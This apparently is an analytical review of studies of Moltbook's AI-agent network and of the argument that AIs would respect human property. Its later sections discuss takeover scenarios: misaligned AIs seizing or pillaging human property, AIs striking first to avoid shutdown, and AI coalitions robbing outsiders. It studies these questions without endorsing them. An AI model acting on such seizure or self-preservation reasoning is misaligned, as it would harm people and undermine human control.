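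The two groups disagree about whether a complaint without consequences counts as enforcement. If enforcement has to make breaking a norm less attractive, there is little sign of it. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. There may be more enforcement where safety is at stake. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Manik and Wang, in which posts containing instructions for other agents were more likely to attract warnings against unsafe behaviour.

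How closely communities appear to stick to their topics depends on how researchers sort the posts. Li, Ma and colleagues found that 73% of posts in the philosophy community were about consciousness and the identity of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the most common topic in that community was AI and technology, and that 92.5% of communities mixed nearly all topics. An agent's post about whether it is conscious could be sorted under consciousness and identity or under AI and technology.

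### Do votes change what agents do?

Feng and colleagues calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one, for about 45,000 agents. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% among those with karma of around 5. They conclude that agents, especially popular ones, post more after a success.

Part of this pattern would appear even if votes had no effect. Suppose an agent writes n posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular. On average, a share (n − 1)/(2n) of its posts comes after the most popular one. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and 47.5% for an agent with twenty. Agents with little karma often had few posts, so their shares should be low anyway. This effect alone does not explain a share of 60%. Success may have encouraged these agents to post more, but older posts have also had more time to collect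 votes, so an agent's most popular post is more likely to be an early one.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with each agent's description of itself. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their description after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. But posts also drift from the descriptions over time. Among agents active for at least a week, similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. That decline is smaller, so votes may have added to the drift, but the comparison does not separate the effect of votes from that of time.

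In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a better test. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the successful ones. Shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results, so agents did not seem to learn from votes what to write about. An agent's posts also did not become more like a post it had commented on.

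These findings are compatible, because an agent can drift away from its description without moving towards what earned it votes, and it can post more often without changing the subject. The shuffled scores make Li, Li and Zhou's result more reliable than the before-and-after comparison. Their study's main limits are that it covers only agents with at least twenty posts and ends on 8 February, just before the flood of token posts.

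### Who gets the attention

Price and colleagues report that 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes in the first twelve days. The Gini coefficient was 0.992 for upvotes but 0.601 for the number of posts, so the inequality came mainly from how agents responded to posts rather than how much each agent wrote.

A few accounts had a large effect on that figure. Without the top 16, the coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.837, which is still very high. The vote counts are also doubtful. One post had 886,840 upvotes, over seven times the number of agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues ever saw post or comment. Most of those votes must have come from silent accounts or faulty counting. No post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data had more than 7,858 upvotes.

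Li, Ma and colleagues measured influence by comments instead of votes. They used PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if many others respond to it, especially others with high scores. The top ten of 22,021 agents held 7.3% of the total score, about 160 times an equal share. They argue that influence goes to agents that provide useful services. The top account, eudaemon_0, describes itself as a guide to the site, and the second, MoltReg, offers a tool for connecting to it.

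This argument rests on a few self-descriptions. Li, Ma and colleagues did not check whether agents that offer services rank higher than those that don't, and they describe two of the top five as known for community engagement and philosophy. Agents' descriptions also often don't match their behaviour on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 18% of agents call themselves helpers or assistants, and that 98% never post in a community that matches their description.

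Li, Li and Zhou came to a very different conclusion, that Moltbook has no lasting leaders. They calculated PageRank separately for each day and found that the leading accounts kept changing. The share held by the top accounts also dropped sharply after the first few days. But an agent can lead overall without leading on most days, as in this invented example of comments received:

| Agent | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
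|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

One account can be far ahead in total even when the leader changes each day, and something similar may have happened on Moltbook. The account eudaemon_0 has the highest PageRank in both Price and colleagues' data and Li, Ma and colleagues' data, and it received the most comments in Li, Li and Zhou's data. All three datasets cover roughly the same days, so they do not show that it stayed influential later.

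Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking agents to name the most influential users or the most notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed, and those recommendations did not agree with one another. The lack of comments on the other 30 means little, because about 60% of all posts on Moltbook get none. The invalid answers are more informative, but there were too few replies to establish what agents in general believe.

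Zerhoudi and colleagues question whether votes measure anything. The correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was just 0.063, and between karma and activity 0.050, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The five accounts with the most karma had 551,000 points between them but averaged only ten posts each. The researchers conclude that these accounts did not earn their karma by taking part. However, a single hugely popular post could also give an account that much karma, and length is a poor measure of quality, so these figures do not prove that votes carry little information, though that may well be true.

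The four groups worked with rather different data:

| Study | Data up to | Posts | Measure of influence | Links between agents that run both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | 122,438 | Comments and replies over the whole period | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | 20,040 | Upvotes, and comments over the whole period | 1.0% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | 290,251 | Comments and replies, day by day | Not reported |
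| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | Upvotes and karma | 3.3% |

The values in the last column differ partly because the studies counted links differently. Li, Ma and colleagues included replies to comments, so an author who answered a commenter was linked to them in both directions, whereas Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts. Price and colleagues also had far fewer posts than Li, Li and Zhou for the same twelve days, so their sample may not be typical.

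Inequality can be great even when the leaders change from day to day, so the dispute over hierarchy is smaller than it looks. The groups do disagree about why some agents get more attention. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute it to the services these agents provide, while Zerhoudi and colleagues think rank has little to do with what an agent contributes. Neither group tested its explanation against the other's.

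### How an early lead can grow

Luck could also produce such inequality through preferential attachment, in which agents that already have more attention are more likely to receive more. On Moltbook this could happen through the rankings, since a post with early votes is easier to find and so gets more votes.

Suppose agents A, B and C have received 6, 3 and 1 comments. In the simplest version, the chance of getting the next comment is proportional to these numbers. A general version, which Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, apply to intermediate results in teamwork, first raises each number to a power β:

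| β | A (6 comments) | B (3 comments) | C (1 comment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

With β = 0, past attention makes no difference. With β = 1, an early accident can have a lasting effect. If two identical agents start with one comment each, whichever gets the next comment has a two-thirds chance of getting the one after that. In the long run, the leader's share of comments is equally likely to settle anywhere between 50% and 100%. With β = 2, one of the two agents eventually gets almost all the comments.

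Price and colleagues divided Moltbook's agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, and the next three averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. The medians were much closer, at 21 for the earliest group and 1 for the last. Preferential attachment would produce this pattern, but the early agents also had more time to collect votes, less competition and perhaps more skilled owners, so Price and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

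Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got any response. Of the posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma, 96% got a response, compared with 54% across the site. This relationship is partly circular, because upvotes on those posts count towards the author's karma. A fairer test would compare similar posts of the same age by authors whose karma differed before they posted.

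### Elites in teams of agents

In April 2026, Venkatesh and Cui reported experiments in which teams of 8 to 512 language-model agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All agents in a team had the same model, prompt and tools. The researchers recorded each time an agent revised, disputed, merged or otherwise built on an earlier result.

Results that had already attracted work were more likely to attract more, and this effect grew with team size. Work also became concentrated among fewer agents, and in large teams the busiest tenth of active agents did up to about 34% of it, compared with 10% if work were shared equally. The busiest agents did a larger share of the work where a result's popularity did more to attract further work (a correlation of 0.97).

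Venkatesh and Cui call these busy agents "intellectual elites", which overstates the finding. Chance alone gives the busiest agents more than an equal share of the work. If two tasks are assigned at random to two agents, one agent gets both half the time, so the busier one does 75% of the work on average. In some teams, the researchers also made one agent a hub through which the others communicated, and hubs have an advantage in any network, as in the naming game. A result may also attract more work because it is useful rather than because it is already popular.

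The practical problem that came with concentration was that agents started new lines of work and disputed old ones faster than they merged the results. For each step that opened or extended a line of work, there were 0.21 merges in small teams with short chains of work and 0.07 in the longest chains of the largest teams. Of the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed.

Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule that made agents merge results whenever merging fell too far behind. This raised success rates by 2% to 12% compared with the same teams without the rule, and reduced the busiest agents' share of the work. The agents shared the same goals, so doing more of the work did not bring an agent a larger reward.

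## The argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own

AI agents may one day own property and together be strong enough to take everything humans own. Several writers argue that the agents would have a selfish reason not to. They reason that agents with different aims need secure property and reliable contracts among themselves, and that attacking human holdings would endanger the rules that protect the agents' own property. If this is right, human property could be safe even among AIs that care nothing for people.

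### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made the argument in 2009 in *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks what our neighbours want matters less than whether we and they accept the same law for settling disputes. If they get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, their other aims hardly affect us. Hanson compares living with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. If the robots use the same law with us as among themselves, we could live comfortably on our savings.

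The argument has four premises:

1. AIs have different aims and none can overpower all the others, so each needs rules that protect what it owns.
2. The same rules protect humans.
3. An AI that takes human property makes its own less secure, because other agents come to expect more seizures.
4. That loss is larger than what the AI could gain.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive applies this argument to an AI that only wants to make paperclips. The AI would estimate how many it could make by revolting and how many by taking part in the economy. If there are many AIs and none can win a revolution alone, taking part in the economy may yield more paperclips.

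In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which AIs are property. They describe humans and misaligned AIs (those with goals humans do not want) as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best to destroy or permanently disempower the other, although the conflict would do great harm to both. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says current law probably makes a catastrophe more likely. He and Goldstein would let sufficiently capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as corporations can. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they emphasize contracts most.

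In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) adds that an AI with legal freedoms has less reason to deceive people, because it can pursue its goals openly. He contrasts granting such freedoms with "AI control", which aims to keep unaligned AIs from gaining independence.

A simple calculation shows what each proposal contributes. Suppose an AI could seize human property worth V, at a cost of C in fighting. It would also lose T, the value of its future trade with humans, and L, the damage to the security of its own property. It leaves humans alone if

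C + T + L > V.

With V = 10, C = 2 and T = 9, trade and the cost of fighting are together enough to keep the peace, even if L is zero. If human work loses most of its value and T falls to 1, L must be greater than 7. An AI that can neither own anything nor keep what it earns has little or no T or L, so only the cost of fighting restrains it. Contract rights raise T, and property rights raise L by giving the AI something to lose. Hanson's retired humans have few skills to sell, so their safety depends mostly on L.

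This calculation leaves out fear. An AI that expects humans to shut it down may attack first, even if it would gain more from peace. Legal rights reduce that fear only if the AI believes humans will not repeal them.

Guive also argues that letting AIs demand wages would give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment, because they would recover their training costs only from AIs that wanted to pay them back. But an AI that hands all its earnings to its creator has no property of its own to protect. The more successfully companies train AIs to hand over their earnings, the less reason those AIs have to respect human property for the sake of their own.

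### Who counts as an owner

In the best-known reply, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that capable AIs could respect one another's property but not that of humans. L would then be close to zero, because if every AI understands that the rules protect only AIs, one that robs a human gives the others no reason to fear for their own property.

Guive considers versions of this reply in which property rights might cover only a single superintelligent agent, or only agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate. He answers that existing property rights are a focal point, an arrangement that each agent expects the others to pick. He acknowledges that his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another focal point.

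Denying humans property rights could leave AIs unsure who will be excluded next. If AIs differ widely in ability and newer ones keep overtaking older ones, an AI just above the cutoff for owning property may worry that the others will raise it, and so have reason to defend the property of everyone less able, including humans. But this works only if abilities form a fairly continuous range. A wide gap between humans and the weakest AI with property would be an obvious place to set the cutoff. The distinction between humans and machines is even clearer, and no AI could ever fall on the human side of it. Even a meaningless colour was enough to support two different norms in Axtell and colleagues' bargaining model.

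Human societies have also secured property rights for some people and not others. Before the Civil War, American courts enforced contracts among free citizens while treating enslaved people as property.

According to the LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the law works because whenever a strong agent tries to dominate a weak one, a still stronger group is ready to stop it. This protects humans as long as most of that group, weighted by power, stays committed to the law. Majorities today could take a minority's property but seldom do. The reasons for this restraint may carry over to AIs if they lie in institutions or in what any agent would want, but may not if they lie in human empathy or conformity.

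### Why small owners defend each other

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) offers a way to test whether self-interest alone can protect a weak owner. In a pillage game, there are no courts or contracts, and any coalition can take from a less powerful one with certainty and without losing anything. A weaker attacker never wins, although it could in the contests between hawks and doves. In the version where wealth is power, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth.

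Suppose A owns half of everything and B and C own a quarter each. A is stronger than either of the others and could rob them in turn:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After A robs B | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| After A robs C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A robbed B, C would lose nothing at first, but it can see it would be next. If C sides with B, the two have as much power as A, and A can't rob them without having more. B can't rob C alone because they are equally strong. A could help B rob C, but if A kept any of the loot, it would own more than half and could then rob B. If B kept all of it, A would have no reason to help. So all three keep what they have, even though A and B don't care about C.

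Jordan looked for a stable set of divisions. No coalition can profitably move the group from one division in a stable set to another, but for any division outside the set, some coalition can profitably move the group to one inside. When wealth is power, there is exactly one such set. In each of its divisions, every owner holds either nothing or a share from the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With three owners, one can have everything, two can have half each, or they can hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

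An equal three-way split is not stable, because any two owners can rob the third and end up with half each. A weak owner is therefore safe only if its wealth is needed to keep the others in balance. The stable set also includes divisions where one agent owns everything, so the game shows that small owners can be safe, not that they are likely to be.

The result also depends on what bystanders do. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, point out that C must join the defence before anyone has taken anything from it. Jordan's agents do this because they act on where they expect the raids to end. If bystanders stay neutral until a raid affects their own holdings, the only stable divisions among agents that look ahead give everything to one agent or half each to two. The argument about AIs therefore requires other AIs to defend human property while their own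 is still safe.

### When the strong can trust one another

Distrust among the strong can protect the weak even if bystanders stay neutral. Suppose four agents own a quarter each, and A and B consider robbing the other two. They could take D's share, then C's, and finish with half each. But after the first raid, A and B would have 3/8 each and C would still have 1/4. A could then rob C alone and hold 5/8, enough to rob B as well. B could do the same to A. If A and B each expect the other to try this, neither will want to rob D in the first place.

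Dutta and Vohra show that four equal holdings are stable if everyone expects each coalition to make whatever move is best for its members. Under a weaker condition, agents can also consistently expect A and B to stay loyal to each other, in which case the raids happen.

Yudkowsky's reply becomes stronger here, because AIs that can coordinate unusually well could agree to rob outsiders and then stop. More reliable promises would help AIs trade with humans but could also help them combine against humans. C could still prevent the first raid by siding with D, since each side would then own half, but it would have to do so before A and B became too strong.

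### An owner with no strength besides wealth

Wealth gives agents power, but they may have other sources of it. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, give each agent a fixed strength that counts toward its power alongside its wealth. They suggest that this strength could come from better internal cohesion or a central location. AIs might get it from speed or control over computers that everyone depends on.

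Suppose A and B are AIs with a strength of 0.6 each, and C is a human owner with a strength of 0. They again own 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their power is now 1.1, 0.85 and 0.25. B no longer needs help to rob C. After taking C's quarter, B has as much wealth and power as A, so neither can rob the other. A has lost nothing and is in no greater danger, so it has no reason to defend C. The seizure therefore does not set off any others, and the AIs' property is secure even though B took all of C's.

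Greater wealth would not necessarily save C. If A and C owned half each, A would have a power of 1.1 against C's 0.5. The table gives the stable divisions for several combinations of strength:

| Strength of A, B and C | Stable divisions |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | One has everything, two have 1/2 each, or one has 1/2 and the others 1/4 each |
| 0.2, 0, 0 | No stable set |
| 0.6, 0, 0 | One has everything, A has 0.2 and one other has 0.8, or A has 0.2 and the others 0.4 each |
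| 1.2, 0, 0 | A has everything |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0 | No stable set |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | A or B has everything, or A and B have 1/2 each |

When only A has a strength of 0.6, B and C can still hold 0.4 each, because together they match A and each needs the other. But if B is as strong as A, C gets nothing in any stable division. This is a problem for the premise that humans are safer when there are many AIs, because a second strong agent can replace the human as the ally that keeps the first in check.

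If A and B are equally strong, this happens whenever their strength is above 0.5. Even with no wealth of its own, each can then take half of all wealth from C. At lower positive strengths, no stable set exists, so the theory does not predict who keeps what. Kerber and colleagues find that many combinations of strength have no stable set, and they regard this as a weakness of the model.

An agent somewhat weaker than the others can still keep a share of the wealth, because it can be a useful ally. If two agents have strength 1.5 and a third, C, has strength 1.1, any two of them can overpower the other, however the wealth is divided. There are then three stable divisions, each splitting the wealth equally between two agents, and C gets half in two of them. If C's strength were above zero but no more than 1, there would be no stable set. If it were zero, there would be one, but C would get nothing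 in any stable division.

In the pillage game, fighting uses up no resources and trade brings no gains, so the game isolates the protection that comes from other owners' fear of being next. Kerber and colleagues suggest that adding production would favour divisions where everyone owns something, because an agent left with nothing produces nothing. That would help humans as long as their work, or the use they make of their property, is worth something to the AIs.

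### Keeping the rights and losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control over how economies and governments develop even if nobody takes anything from them and they keep every legal right they have today. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AIs come to supply these, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

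Suppose humans and AIs start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows by 3% a year while AI wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years, even with no theft, humans have more than four times their original wealth, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to 3.6%.

Hanson would answer that the fourfold increase matters more than the share. He expects humans to have a comfortable place in the robots' world without being central to it. The AIs would also gain less by taking a smaller share, so even a slight risk to their own property might deter them. His answer addresses the worry about poverty fairly well, provided the prices of things people need do not rise as fast as AI wealth. It largely concedes that humans would lose influence. Without influence, people also cannot stop lawful changes that hurt them, such as a tax on idle land or a narrower definition of ownership, just as people who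 have lost the vote cannot block the next change to the voting rule.

Legal rights for AIs may also make this problem worse. While AIs are property, their earnings go to their human owners. If AIs own what they earn, they have less reason to revolt, but human wealth falls behind AI wealth sooner. Salib and Goldstein's proposal addresses violent conflict, so a slow loss of human influence would need another remedy.

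People could also lose ground through the contracts they sign. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, study differences in power that arise when some people have better AI agents than others, or more of them. They distinguish three dimensions:

- **Availability:** whether a person can get an agent at all, and can afford and operate it.
- **Quality:** how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools it can use, and how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent may do well in negotiation and badly in customer service.
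- **Quantity:** how many agents a person can run at once.

Earlier technology also favoured the rich, but Sharp and colleagues see two new features in AI agents. One person can direct many agents as a workforce, and the agents bargain directly with one another. A tenant and a large landlord may have the same right to refuse a lease, yet the landlord's agents may have studied far more contracts. In Young's bargaining model, if each landlord's agent sees 90 past bargains and each tenant's agent sees 10, landlords end up with nine tenths of whatever the two sides divide, even when both sides have equal rights and follow the rules.

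Agents could also narrow such gaps. Sharp and colleagues note that cheap agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and handle paperwork for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Several less capable agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, although near-identical copies add little. One proposal they discuss, universal basic agency, would entitle everyone to an agent capable enough to be useful. This would improve the terms people get but would not protect them if stronger agents stopped recognising their property.

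### What evidence could decide

Whether AIs need property rights among themselves depends on how much their aims differ. Copies of one model might pool their holdings and act as a single owner. Researchers could test this by giving copies separate holdings and different users, then seeing whether each copy defends its holdings against the others.

People's wages and their share of income also measure, at least in part, the value of trade with humans. If AIs can do nearly everything more cheaply, both should fall, and the argument will depend more on AIs' fear for their own property. Even then, trade could stay valuable if people own land or other things that AIs want to rent.

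The argument depends on whether robbing a weak outsider makes strong agents feel less secure, and there is little evidence on this. An experiment could give language-model agents property and let stronger ones take from weaker ones. In some groups, all the weak owners would carry a visible mark, and in others the marks would be assigned at random. After the first theft, researchers could check whether other strong agents defend the victim, guard their own property more closely or stop trading with the thief. A weaker reaction when the victim belongs to a marked class would support Yudkowsky's reply. Researchers could also compare groups whose abilities vary along a continuous range with groups split into two distant clusters, to test whether agents protect the weakest because they fear being excluded next.

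Earlier experiments offer only hints. In Chen's study, an arbitrary group name had little effect until agents had seen groups favour their own members, so the distinction between humans and AIs may matter more after a history of conflict. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, the victims of the cheating host never proposed removing the host's agents. Agents that don't band together to defend themselves seem unlikely to do so to defend humans, though stronger models or agents with more at stake might behave differently.

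Sharp and colleagues propose testing how agents of different capability fare in controlled negotiations, and tracking how the use of agents varies by income and region. Such data could show how much equal rights are worth to people with weaker agents. The data could not settle whether a secure income is enough for people who no longer influence the rules, because that depends on what people should value.
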